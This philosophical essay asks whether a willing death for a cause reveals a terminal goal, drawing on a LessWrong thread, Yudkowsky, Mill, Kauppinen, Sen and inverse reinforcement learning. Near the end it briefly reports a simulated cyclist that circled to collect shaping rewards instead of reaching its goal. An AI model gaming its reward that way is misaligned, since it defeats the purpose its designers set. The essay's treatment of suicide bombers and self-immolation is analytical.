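# Does Dying for a Cause Show That It Was a Terminal Goal?

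## The question and the terms it uses

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something they want because they believe it leads to something else they want. Philosophers have long made this distinction, often in terms of ends and means, and they apply it to any agent, meaning anything that acts on goals. The distinction is hard to apply to people who die for a cause. Someone who gives up their life for a country, a faith or a child plainly wanted something very much, and it is natural to conclude that they wanted it for its own sake. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what an act, even dying, can show about the goals behind it.

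A version of this question came up in 2014 in the comments on *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*, a post by Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing reasoning, ethics and artificial intelligence. Dixon-Luinenburg had written about stammering whenever friends asked for a list of terminal goals, and about relying on traits such as loyalty for guidance instead. One commenter objected that there was no evidence that most people have terminal goals, and another suggested survival as one that most people have. A doubter wondered whether people want survival itself or only the things that being alive allows, since many would not choose to stay alive in a vegetative state. The reply was that wanting to survive is different from wanting one's brain-dead body to survive.

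One commenter then asked whether a cause is "more-than-terminal" if somebody persuades a person to die for it. One possible answer was that survival had never been a terminal goal for that person, but the commenter distrusted this answer because it had "a just so quality". A just-so story is an explanation made to fit a known fact, and it could have been made to fit a different fact just as easily. The commenter wrote that you can find a terminal goal in any life history, but you can't predict anything.

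One reply held that people have several terminal values, that these routinely conflict, and that people settle the conflicts sometimes by weighing costs and benefits and sometimes by hormones. Someone answered that a person whose values are this disordered has no terminal values at all. Another reply said that a willing death shows only that survival was not the person's sole terminal goal, though it might still have been one of them. The commenter Lumifer objected to the question's wording, saying that "terminal" describes values a person cannot explain by pointing to other values, just as a mathematician cannot derive an axiom from the other axioms. The term does not mean "most important".

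Much of the quarrel turned on that one word.

### Ends and means

The LessWrong usage goes back, as a commenter in the thread noted, to *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI. In his opening example, a person who wants chocolate pockets their car keys to drive to a supermarket a mile away. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, and the person takes the keys back out. The person still wants chocolate as much as before, and orders a chocolate pizza, but no longer wants to carry the keys because the person no longer believes that carrying them will lead to chocolate.

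In this example the chocolate is the terminal goal and the keys are instrumental. English hides the difference, because people use the word "want" for both. Yudkowsky's second example is somebody who wants to save a sister's life and also wants to give her penicillin. To pull the two wants apart he sets out a small model of choice with four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and a conditional probability function that gives the chance of each outcome under each action. An action's expected utility is the sum, over all the outcomes, of the utility of the outcome times its probability given the action:

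EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the sibling assigns utility 1 to the sister living and 0 to her dying, and believes she will live with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. Giving the drug then scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. If the sibling comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, the two probabilities swap, so withholding the drug scores 0.9 and giving it scores 0.3. The utilities haven't changed, so the sibling wants the sister to live exactly as much as before, but will now fight to keep penicillin away from her.

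A terminal goal is an entry in the utility function, while an instrumental goal, such as getting penicillin, has no entry there. Instrumental goals do not appear in the simplest model, where actions lead straight to outcomes. Yudkowsky brings them back by adding the steps in between. If some state B reliably leads to C, an agent who wants C can save effort by planning for B. B is valued as a planning shortcut, so an agent who plans well stops pursuing it when it no longer leads to C.

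Yudkowsky also applies the model to a case of self-sacrifice. He imagines a philosopher who defends psychological egoism, the thesis that every person's only terminal goals concern that person's own good. The philosopher says that a mother who claims to care about her son really wants the happiness of believing that he is well. If she then dies pushing him out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must still have valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky answers that the philosopher has switched from a claim about utility, which belongs to outcomes, to one about expected utility, which belongs to actions. The model's agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so the philosopher's reply is true of any choice and doesn't show which outcome the mother was trying to bring about.

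Yudkowsky answers this defence of egoism well, but his answer has a consequence he does not draw. If the fact that "she valued that choice above all the others" does not show that her own feelings were the end, it cannot show on its own that her son's life was the end. To establish that, we would need to know more, such as what she thought would happen if she jumped and if she didn't.

### How strongly a person wants something

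Some commenters under *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics* used "terminal" in a quite different sense. When one claimed a strong terminal goal of eating delicious barbecue, another asked whom they would kill if somebody stood between them and good barbecue. The objector took "terminal" to mean final, as in a terminal illness, and a final goal to be one that nothing overrides. In that sense, the objector said, nobody could have several terminal goals unless those goals never competed.

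The answers to this were fairly decisive. One commenter gave a utility function with two terms, U = A + B. Both terms are terminal, since the agent values neither for the sake of anything else, but the agent will still not destroy all of B to get a little more A. Another commenter imagined a woman who values only two things for their own sake, eating bacon and people not suffering extreme anguish, and who cares far more about the anguish. She comes to value health, friends and money because they tend to lead to less anguish and more bacon. One day she is able to have an extra slice of bacon, but eating it would indirectly leave hundreds of strangers thousands of dollars poorer. She doesn't eat it, even though bacon is a terminal value for her and the strangers' money is only instrumental, because poverty so often leads to anguish.

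There are two ways to rank what a person wants, by importance and by explanation. A person who keeps asking "and why do I want that?" eventually reaches something they just want, and that is a terminal goal. It may be very small, such as one commenter's example of the feeling of sun on the skin. Money is the usual example of the opposite, an important goal that isn't terminal. People work for it for decades and some commit crimes for it, but most would have no use for it if it bought nothing.

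The strength of a goal is how much an agent will give up for it, which is separate from whether the goal is terminal. The objector also raised the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI from discussions of AI risk that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. If a terminal goal could be overridden, the objector argued, it should be possible to persuade such a machine to stop making paperclips. The reply was that the machine can't be persuaded because paperclips are its only goal, and that if it had a second terminal goal, it would have to trade the two off.

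There are two reasons to prefer the explanatory sense of "terminal" here, though people can define the word as they like. The first, given with the bacon example, is that goals which override everything are very rare, so a word reserved for them would be of little use in describing ordinary motivation. The second is specific to sacrifice. If "terminal" meant "stronger than anything else", dying for a cause would nearly make it terminal by definition, because the person has given up almost everything for it. In the explanatory sense the question stays open. Suppose an organiser dies for land reform because she believes it will feed the children of her district. Land reform outweighed her own life, but it was still a means to feeding them, and its strength as a goal does not make it terminal or "more-than-terminal".

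### How an instrumental goal gives itself away

A belief separates the organiser's land reform from the chocolate. Yudkowsky describes instrumental value as "strictly dependent on beliefs-of-fact", provided that the utility function stays fixed. An instrumental goal rests on a belief about what it leads to, and it lapses when the agent loses that belief. This suggests that one can tell whether a goal is instrumental or terminal by changing what an act leads to, or what the agent believes it leads to, and seeing whether the agent still does it. This procedure can be called an "altered-situation test". The radio report about the earthquake was an example.

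Yudkowsky himself raises the first difficulty with this test. If the sibling believed that saving the sister's life would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the sibling would weep and withhold the penicillin. It would be silly to conclude that her life had only ever been a means to keeping the Earth out of a black hole. The sibling values her life as much as before, but now believes that saving it would cause something worse. A fair test therefore has to remove the goal's expected benefit without adding a new harm. If the organiser gave up on land reform after learning that it would leave the children hungrier, that would prove little, since she might have wanted land reform for itself and wanted fed children more. A better test is whether she would still want the reform after learning that it would make no difference to the children.

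If she learns this and carries on, feeding the children was not her only reason, but land reform may still be a means to something else, such as the respect of her comrades. Each time she persists after losing a belief, she rules out only that belief as her sole reason. A goal can also be both terminal and instrumental. The barbecue enthusiast gave the example of sex, which people want for itself and for the other needs it meets. If someone stops believing that such a goal meets other needs, the goal weakens but doesn't disappear.

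Habit also makes terminal goals harder to identify. In the bacon example, nobody has time to trace every choice back to anguish and bacon, so the woman takes health, friends and money to heart and mostly treats them like her terminal goals. A person like that may go on pursuing a means for a while after the reason for it has gone. She also cannot simply report which of her goals are terminal. Yudkowsky gives the example of a campaigner who wants to ban guns in order to reduce crime. The campaigner wants less crime for the sake of human lives and happiness, but this takes a moment to notice because reducing crime sounds like a terminal goal. National independence or the victory of a party could easily be a means to something else in the same way. Yudkowsky thinks that people can often work out where their values come from by asking themselves "would you do X if Y?", though he calls the work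 error-prone and likens it to archaeology. Someone who has died cannot answer such questions, and nobody can rerun the organiser's last day with one belief changed.

### Reveal, create, predict

The exchange on LessWrong confused some questions that have different answers and need different evidence. One is whether a sacrifice reveals a terminal goal, or how much more reason the organiser's death for land reform gives us to think that she wanted it for its own sake. This question is about what was already in her mind when she acted, and her death is evidence of it.

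Sacrifice may also create terminal goals. The organiser may have taken up land reform purely to feed children and then, after losing her job and spending two years in prison over it, come to want it whether or not it fed anyone. Her sacrifices would then have helped cause the goal, and having it at the end of her life would not show that she had it when she started. The word "persuaded" in the original question allows for this. It also allows for persuasion that changes what a person believes about consequences and leaves every terminal goal in place.

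The commenter's complaint about just-so stories was about prediction. It raises the question of whether anyone who knew the organiser at twenty could have said what she would die for. A goal attribution is a claim that an agent has a certain goal, made to explain or predict what the agent does. An after-the-fact attribution is made by someone who already knows the behaviour it explains, such as a biographer who knows how the subject's life ended.

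Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A police officer who has arrested the organiser ten times may predict with confidence that she will not back down, yet have no idea whether she ultimately wants land reform or fed children. A terminal goal that formed in the last month of her life would still be real, even though friends who knew her at twenty could not have named it.

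## What follows from a willing death, and what does not

If someone knowingly goes to their death when they could have done something else, they preferred that course, as they saw it, to the alternatives they saw. For example, if the organiser knew that she could flee the district and live, but stayed to die for land reform, then she did not want a longer life more than everything she thought staying would bring.

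A willing death shows only what the person preferred among the options she believed she had. Someone who thought the soldiers would fire over her head did not knowingly go to her death. Someone who believed that her death would start an uprising still preferred that outcome, even if nobody noticed her death. Someone who never realised that the back door was unlocked has not shown that she preferred death to escape. And someone who expected the soldiers to shoot her whatever she did has shown only which way of dying she preferred.

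### From the choice to a ranking

The person ranks whole courses of action, including everything she expects each to bring, so we can learn little about her ends from her ranking. Suppose the organiser values both her survival and land reform for their own sake, survival at 10 and reform at 50. She believes that staying will certainly kill her but will raise the chance of reform from 0.2 to 0.5. Staying then scores 0.5 × 50 = 25. Leaving scores 10 for her survival plus 0.2 × 50 for the chance of reform, for a total of 20. So she stays and dies, even though survival was one of her terminal goals.

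Now suppose she assigns the 50 to feeding the children of her district, which she thinks depends entirely on reform. The numbers are the same, so she makes the same choice, but reform, the cause she dies for, is only a means. The 10 for survival could be instrumental too, if she wanted to live only to see her daughter grow up. Her death therefore doesn't show whether she valued reform or survival for its own sake.

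According to one LessWrong reply, a willing death at least shows that survival was not the person's only terminal goal. This is nearly right, but it depends on what the person believed about death. Someone who believes that martyrs live forever and deserters do not could die willingly even if her only terminal goal were to go on existing. Her death would show only that prolonging her life on earth was not her sole terminal goal.

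### Risking death, choosing it and seeking it

In *Dying for a Cause* (2021), the philosopher Antti Kauppinen defines taking up a cause as committing oneself to trying to right a wrong. Fighting for a cause tends to be dangerous because somebody usually benefits from the wrong and is powerful enough to have kept it in place. Among people who die for a cause, Kauppinen distinguishes those who accept a risk of death, those who choose an act that they know will lead to their death, and those who aim at death.

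Those who accept a risk try to stay alive as far as their work allows. Kauppinen's example is Hans Scholl, a leader of the White Rose, a student group that distributed leaflets against the Nazis. A death of this kind does not by itself show that the person ranked the cause above their life. Suppose survival is worth 10 to someone who sees a one in ten chance that the police will catch and kill them. The expected loss is 1, so the risk is worth taking if the cause is worth slightly more than 1 to them. Scholl thought his own chances were much worse than that, but a biographer has to establish what the person thought the odds were before saying how much they were willing to give up.

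A hunger striker who refuses food to the end chooses an act they know will kill them, but they don't aim at death, since they would eat if the government gave in. Kauppinen puts Hans's sister Sophie in the same category, because she refused a chance to save herself by recanting. In these cases the person ranked the course that led to death above one in which they lived, but we still don't know what they wanted from that course.

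The Buddhist monk Thích Quảng Đức sought death when he burned himself in public during the Vietnam War to draw attention to religious inequality. Such deaths may not be the best evidence that someone wanted a cause for its own sake, because a death meant to attract attention is itself a means. The person may also have wanted a martyr's death and found an occasion for it in the cause, a possibility that hardly arises with someone who tries to stay alive. Kauppinen suspects that many suicide bombers don't seek death. He thinks they use themselves as "guidance devices for explosives" and would save themselves if they could.

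One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine a rescue. Kauppinen imagines that rebels in the German army had saved Hans Scholl at the last minute, and says that this would have taken nothing away from the purpose of his resistance. Đức might also have accepted the same publicity without the fire. Only someone who wanted martyrdom itself would be sorry to survive. Imagining a rescue therefore helps show whether the person wanted to die, but not whether the cause was terminal, because an organiser who wants land reform only for the children's sake would also be glad to be rescued.

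Kauppinen also distinguishes deaths that served the cause from deaths that did not. Irina Slavina, a Russian journalist, burned herself to death in 2020 in protest at the harassment of independent journalists, and her death seems to have changed nothing. He suggests that part of her aim was to show that some people in Russia still had the integrity to choose death over submission, and that she succeeded in that. This may well be true of Slavina, but we could attribute the same kind of aim to anyone whose death changed nothing, because the death itself always fulfils it. The claim about her aim would therefore need support from what she said or did beforehand.

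### Alcestis and the martyr

Philosophers disagreed about why people die willingly long before psychologists studied the question. Plato's *Symposium* gives two explanations for one such death, that of Alcestis. In the legend, her husband, King Admetus, can escape death if somebody dies in his place, and she volunteers after his elderly parents refuse. Phaedrus, one of the speakers, takes this to show that only lovers are willing to die for each other. Later (208c–e), Socrates reports the opinion of Diotima, a wise woman who taught him about love. She is sure that Alcestis would not have died for Admetus, and Achilles would not have followed his friend Patroclus into death, unless they had expected people to remember their virtue for ever. In her view, people will do anything for undying fame, and the better they are the more they will do, because they are in love with immortality.

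Diotima proposes an altered-situation test, whether Alcestis would still have died for Admetus if she had expected to be forgotten, and answers no herself. The story doesn't settle the question, because Alcestis dies for Admetus whether she is the devoted wife Phaedrus describes or the seeker of fame Diotima describes. On Diotima's account, even fame is not the terminal goal, because people want it as a way of becoming immortal, so Alcestis would have died out of something close to a wish to survive.

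John Stuart Mill proposed a different end in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he defends the view that only happiness is desirable as an end. Martyrs look like a counterexample because they give up their own happiness for something they prize more. Mill agrees that they do, but he asks what this could be except the happiness of other people or something that happiness requires. He argues that a sacrifice must be for some end beyond itself, and he doubts that a martyr would go through with it without believing that it would spare others from similar sacrifices.

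He then asks whether the martyr would do it if the only effect on others were to make them as unhappy as the martyr. That version isn't a fair test because it adds a new harm, as Yudkowsky's black hole did.

Mill is right that most people who give up their lives do it for something other than the sacrifice itself. It doesn't follow that they want the happiness of others, since they might want the truth to be told or a god to be honoured, whether or not anyone is happier for it. Mill partly concedes this when he says that someone who renounces happiness for any purpose other than the happiness of others deserves no more admiration than an ascetic on top of a pillar. This is a judgement about what people ought to sacrifice themselves for, and it allows that some people do it for other reasons.

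In a modern account similar to Diotima's, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues hold that suicide bombers are typically on a "quest for significance", meaning that they want to matter in the eyes of their group. Kauppinen replies that the bombers might instead care about their group's safety or honour for its own sake. He says we need to know whether they would still risk death if they could gain significance another way, or if they did not think dying would bring it. The best evidence he found for the significance theory is that some attackers turned to terrorism after a personal failure such as losing a job, and that a programme for imprisoned Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka seems to have drawn people away from violence by giving them vocational education.

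The Sri Lankan programme comes closer to an altered-situation test than anything in Plato or Mill, because it actually gave people another way to matter. But a trade also brings an income and new company, so the programme changed several things at once. Kauppinen calls the evidence inconclusive, and he is more sceptical about the part that comes from the Moscow theatre siege of 2002. All the Chechen suicide attackers there had lost relatives to killing or torture by Russian forces or their allies. Kruglanski's group thinks these losses reminded the attackers of death, which made them want to leave a mark on the world. Kauppinen thinks anger or a desire for revenge is a simpler explanation. Losing relatives to natural causes also reminds people of death, and he doubts that it would drive anyone to a suicide attack.

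### Refusing to recant

Diotima and Mill both assume that the martyr is trying to bring something about, but some martyrs may not be. Imagine a prisoner who can go free by signing a renunciation of her faith. She expects nobody to hear of her refusal, and she doesn't think it will help the faith spread. She refuses because she thinks it wrong to deny what she believes, and her guards kill her. She has followed a rule, and it is hard to name an outcome she was pursuing.

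The prisoner may have felt no desire to refuse, but she still preferred refusing if "want" covers any motive whatever. The philosopher Mark Overvold uses the word this way in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980), so that a person who acts from duty "wanted to do his duty". In this sense, her choice too shows how she ranked her options, but "she wanted it most" then means little more than that something moved her to do it.

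The philosopher Chris Heathwood (2011) describes a milder case in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. One explanation, which Heathwood associates with David Hume, is that she must have wanted to be at the soup kitchen more, or she would have left. Another, which he associates with Immanuel Kant, is that her belief about what she ought to do moved her against her desires. Her volunteering fits either explanation.

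We could still call "not denying my faith" one of the prisoner's terminal goals, but it would be an unusual one. Suppose a guard tells her that if she signs, he will stop pressing three other prisoners who are about to give in. She would sign if she wanted as few people as possible to deny the faith, but she will refuse if she is keeping to a rule against denying it herself. An onlooker who thought her goal was to help the faith would then wrongly expect her to sign whenever signing helped. She could also be keeping the rule as a means to something else, such as avoiding damnation.

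### One death, four ends

Suppose that during a war of independence, a courier carries a warning to a town that the enemy is about to attack. She knows that enemy patrols will kill her on the way back. The warning will help to win independence and will save her family, who live in the town. She expects her country to remember her and God to reward her. She has also sworn an oath to deliver every message her commander gives her. Any one of these could be her terminal goal. For each goal, the table shows whether she would still go if it were her only one and a single circumstance changed.

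| Her end | Independence is already assured | Her family is safe abroad | Her death will stay secret and unrewarded | Her commander releases her from the oath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence for its own sake | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her family's safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fame or reward after death | Yes, if people or God will still honour the errand | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeping her oath | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

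In the first column, a treaty has settled the question of independence, but the attack on the town will go ahead anyway, so her family is still in danger. Each end produces a different set of answers. But people saw her act only in the original situation, where all four couriers go to their deaths.

Even a full set of answers would leave some doubt about the courier's terminal goal. Suppose she wants independence only because it will end conscription. She would stay at home once the treaty was signed, because conscription would end without her, so her answers would match the top row. To tell her apart from someone who wants independence for its own sake, we would have to ask, as with the organiser, whether she would still go if independence would not end conscription. The same doubt applies to the other rows; for example, she might keep her oath for its own sake or because she couldn't respect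 herself if she broke it.

The answers can also mislead when a person has more than one end. Suppose the courier's life is worth 10 to her, independence and her family's safety are worth 7 each, and both depend entirely on the warning. Together they are worth 14, so she goes. If either is secured without her, the other isn't enough to outweigh her life, so she answers "no" in both columns. If each were worth 12, either would be enough on its own, and she would answer "yes" in both columns. Someone who changed only one circumstance at a time would then conclude that neither end had motivated her. To test whether they had, that person would have to secure both at once.

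We also can't work out her goal from what her death achieved. If the warning saved her family but the war was lost, that would not show that she went for her family's sake. In *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (2007), the philosopher Douglas Portmore gives the example of Allied prisoners of war who risk their lives to build a bridge over the River Kwai, only for Allied forces to destroy the bridge as soon as it is finished. Their work looks pointless if they did it to get trains across the river. Portmore thinks they more likely worked to feel like human beings instead of caged animals, in which case they got what they wanted.

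Portmore also describes a father who takes a second job to pay for his daughter's education. She dies just before starting college, and he spends the money on a more comfortable retirement, which he would also have thought worth the extra work. His sacrifice was not in vain, but someone judging by how he spent the money would wrongly conclude that he took the job to fund his retirement.

### How could it be a sacrifice?

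If the courier preferred to go, in what sense did she sacrifice anything? Overvold raised this puzzle against a theory of self-interest on which the act most in a person's interest is the one they most want to do, all things considered, when fully informed. Self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and contrary to the person's interest. But if an act is voluntary, it is what the person most wants to do, and if it is also informed, the theory counts it as most in their interest, so nobody could ever sacrifice themselves. Several later philosophers objected that such theories make psychological egoism true by definition.

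His example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He isn't rich, but he has a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. All four sons graduate and live happy lives. The theory implies that the father did what was best for himself, which is hard to believe.

Overvold's solution is to count a desire towards a person's self-interest only if the thing desired could not be the case at a given time unless the person existed at that time. The sons can be at college whether or not their father is alive, so his desire for that doesn't count, and he sacrifices himself by satisfying it at the cost of his life. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much. If someone's strongest desire tonight is for their team to win, and it wins, the night has gone well for them in at least that respect. The restriction also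 excludes the desire for undying fame that Diotima attributes to Alcestis, because people can praise Alcestis after she has ceased to exist. Yet that desire seems clearly self-regarding.

Heathwood prefers to count all of a person's desires, and he judges each possible life by how far it satisfies the desires the person would have while living it. The theory that Overvold attacked instead ranks these lives by the person's present preferences. If the father dies, he satisfies his strongest present desire and has few others left to satisfy. If he lives, he sometimes feels guilty about his sons, but he gets over it and has decades of other desires that he mostly satisfies. The longer life can be much better for him even though he prefers the shorter one.

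Heathwood argues that a person can vividly understand which life would satisfy more of her desires and still prefer the other. In the example, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In one, she would live in decadence and enjoy it while everyone else was miserable, and she would not mind their misery. In the other, she would live a life of toil that she hated while everyone else flourished, and she would not care that they did. She knows that the decadent life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the toil.

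This answers the puzzle well for someone who gives up a long future. It works less well for someone who would have had few satisfactions without the sacrifice. If Alice would have spent her whole evening at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, Heathwood doubts that she gave anything up, though he still thinks she is admirable.

Portmore's paper is about whether achieving a goal is good for the achiever, but his definition of sacrifice also separates preference from welfare. On his account, people sacrifice themselves when they knowingly choose a course that is worse for them in order to make some desired end more likely. If the courier's lifetime welfare would be 40 if she carried the warning and 50 if she stayed at home, her sacrifice is 10. Success can redeem a sacrifice by making the loss less bad for her than a loss suffered for nothing, but it can at most make up for the loss,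 so it would not by itself leave the courier better off than if she had stayed at home. There is some strain in the limiting case, because if success made up for her loss completely, she would be no worse off for having gone, and by the same definition she would seem to have made no sacrifice.

The puzzle is harder for Kauppinen, because he thinks dying for a good cause can benefit the person who dies by making their life more meaningful. He distinguishes three ways a life can have meaning. A life is intelligible if its events fit a kind of story about pursuing some good that the person's culture recognises. It has purpose if the person pursues major aims they have reason to pursue. And it matters if they succeed, not by accident, in a difficult and worthwhile aim they identify with. Dying for a good cause can complete a hero's story even if it achieves nothing. It can give purpose to someone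 for whom the death is itself a worthwhile aim, and it can make a life matter if the death serves the cause. Kauppinen thinks a bad cause can't give people's lives meaning, though it may give them a sense of purpose.

He also holds that meaning is good for a person in itself, so for some people dying might be the best option. Kauppinen replies that it usually isn't, because death deprives them of so much else. He thinks sixty happy years of a life that is not especially meaningful are better for someone than a very meaningful life that ends at twenty. Death can even make a life less meaningful. He imagines a Sophie Scholl who recants, survives the war and spends five decades collecting evidence of Nazi crimes. That life may be more meaningful than the one she actually lived.

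If an undetected heart condition would have killed Sophie a few weeks later anyway, then on his view refusing to recant was best for her and so was not a sacrifice, though her willingness to make one was just as admirable. Whether she sacrificed herself therefore depends partly on a medical fact that had no effect on what she wanted.

Kauppinen also requires that a person who sacrifices themselves correctly believes that the act is worse for them overall. Someone who resists a dictatorship to make their own life meaningful, and thinks this is the best thing for them, does not meet that condition. They would be ready to switch to another project if it offered as much meaning with less personal loss. Someone who simply wants to end the dictatorship would not switch, even if resisting it does make their life meaningful.

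So the couriers in the table did not all sacrifice themselves, although they all knowingly went to the same death. The one who went to save her family, believing that going was worse for her, may well have sacrificed herself. The one who went for a heavenly reward did not, because she thought the reward was worth more than the rest of her life. When we call a death a sacrifice in this sense, we already assume something about why the person chose it, so we can't then use the sacrifice as evidence of what they wanted.

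## What formal theories can recover about ends from choices

Economists and computer scientists have both studied a general form of the courier's case, in which an observer sees what an agent chooses and tries to work out what it wants. Because they state their assumptions exactly, they can sometimes prove that no analysis of the agent's choices can answer a given question about its goals.

### Reading preferences off choices

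In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to study consumers without guessing what went on in their minds. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, we can infer that she ranks the first above the second. Samuelson required only that she be consistent, so she must not buy the second basket on another day when she could have afforded the first. Economists call a ranking inferred in this way a revealed preference.

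The consistency test works best for people who choose often. If a shopper never contradicts her earlier choices, that is some evidence of a stable ranking behind her purchases. The courier will never face her choice again, so her death would pass the test whatever had moved her, even a moment's panic.

The economist Amartya Sen objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that even consistent choices can misrepresent what people care about. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose each cares only about his own sentence but keeps to a rule against betraying a partner. Both stay silent, and an observer concludes that each cares about his partner's sentence too. Sen thought economists exaggerated how hard it is to learn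 what people want by talking to them, and underestimated how hard it is to learn it from behaviour alone.

Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) separates two motives for helping others. If knowing that somebody is being tortured makes you feel sick and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy. If knowing about it makes you no worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you act from commitment. In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is angry when he takes the large one. When asked which he would have taken, the first boy says the small one, and the second replies that he then has nothing to complain about. The first boy's anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of commitment, since a boy who acted from sympathy would have been happy to see his friend get the large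 one. If he had chosen first and taken the small apple, his choice alone would not have shown which motive he had.

Two couriers may make the same trip, one because her family's danger torments her and the other because she thinks she ought to, even though she would feel no worse at home. To distinguish such cases, Sen proposed describing a person by more than one ranking, for instance one for her own welfare and another for what she thinks is right. But her choices alone reveal only the overall ranking that results from these.

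### A utility function has no labels

If someone's choices are consistent enough, an economist can summarize them in a utility function, which gives a higher number to whatever the person ranks higher. Yudkowsky defined the entries in his model's utility function as terminal goals. An economist who builds the function from choices can't assume that its entries are terminal goals, because the economist assigns numbers to whichever outcomes he or she has listed, and each number covers everything the person expects to come with that outcome.

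Suppose the list contains only independence and defeat, and the courier's choices fit a utility of 12 for independence and 0 for defeat. If she wants independence only because it will end conscription, the 12 measures how much she values ending conscription.

Adding conscription to the list helps only if she thinks the country might win and keep conscription, or lose and end it. If she is sure neither can happen, she will make the same choices whether she wants victory or the end of conscription for its own sake, as the organiser did with land reform and the children.

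### Putting numbers on the courier

The courier's choice also shows less about the strength of her goal than it seems to. Let her life count as 1 and independence as C, and leave her other ends aside. She believes that she will certainly die if she goes, and that going will raise the chance of independence from p₀ to p₁. She goes if

(p₁ − p₀) × C > 1

If she believes her death will raise the chance from 20% to 30%, then 0.1 × C must be more than 1, so C must be more than 10. If she believes it will raise the chance from 20% to 100%, C need only be more than 1.25. Her choice looks the same to an onlooker in both cases, but the minimum value she must place on independence is eight times as high in the first.

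Her decision depends on C multiplied by a belief, so we can't work out either without knowing the other. If we know nothing about her beliefs, we can conclude only that C is more than 1, because no errand can raise a probability by more than 100 percentage points.

These figures are lower limits. To find an upper limit, we would need to know of something she refused to do. If she had earlier turned down an equally deadly mission that she thought would add 4 points to the chance, C would be less than 25. Together, the two decisions would put C between 10 and 25, assuming it had not changed in the meantime.

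### Infinite and lexical value

Some people say that their cause is worth infinitely more than their life. Taken literally, this would give the courier no reason to go, because a 30% chance of something infinitely valuable has the same expected value as a 20% chance. It is better to say that independence is lexically prior to survival. The courier then compares her options by the chance of independence and considers her survival only if there is a tie, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letters of two words only if their first letters match.

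A courier with such a ranking would accept certain death to raise the chance of independence by one in a billion. She would also give up a safe evening with her family for any work, however dangerous, that could help the cause at all. Almost everything she does affects the chance of independence a little, so her own survival would hardly ever affect her choices. Standard utility theory excludes such rankings by assuming continuity, which means that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good to her as B.

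We should therefore look for lexical priority in choices about small risks. If the courier once refused to carry a newspaper across the lines because it wasn't worth dying for, and she thought it would have helped even slightly, independence was not lexically prior for her. Her death on an errand that she thought would add 10 points isn't evidence either way, because a courier with C = 11 would have gone too. If she replied that she ignores tiny probabilities, she would also have to turn down each of two thousand errands that added one in two thousand to the chance of victory, although together they would make it certain.

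Even lexical priority shows only how strongly someone wants a goal. If she put ending conscription before everything else, she would give independence the same priority for as long as she thought it was the only way to end conscription.

### From behaviour back to rewards

Computer scientists face the same problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward in each state. The reward is what the state is worth in itself. The state's value also includes the rewards the agent can expect afterwards, usually multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. A state with a low reward and a high value is therefore like an instrumental goal.

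Normally a programmer writes down the rewards and the computer looks for a good policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy the best one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition, which has to hold for every action a:

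(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the rewards, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The formula therefore requires that the agent could never do better by taking another action once and then returning to its policy.

Many reward functions usually pass this test. The function that gives zero to everything always passes, because it makes every action equally good. So the courier's death is formally compatible with her having no ends. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. A biographer who looks for the aim that makes a subject's death most obviously worthwhile does something similar, and likewise has no guarantee that it was the subject's real aim.

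### Rewards along the way

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) had already described a large family of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. The paper is about reward shaping, in which programmers add small rewards along the way to help an agent learn faster. These extra rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In an example from Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a bicycle loses 1 point for each step and gets 100 for reaching its goal. If the programmer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction and no penalty for steps back, the bicycle scores more by riding in circles than by reaching the goal. Researchers who trained a simulated cyclist in the 1990s saw it do this, in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

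The remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add for each step from s to the next state s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent then gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses it when it moves back, so going in circles earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition never changes which policies are best. They also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, rescaling the rewards is the only other change guaranteed to keep the same policies best.

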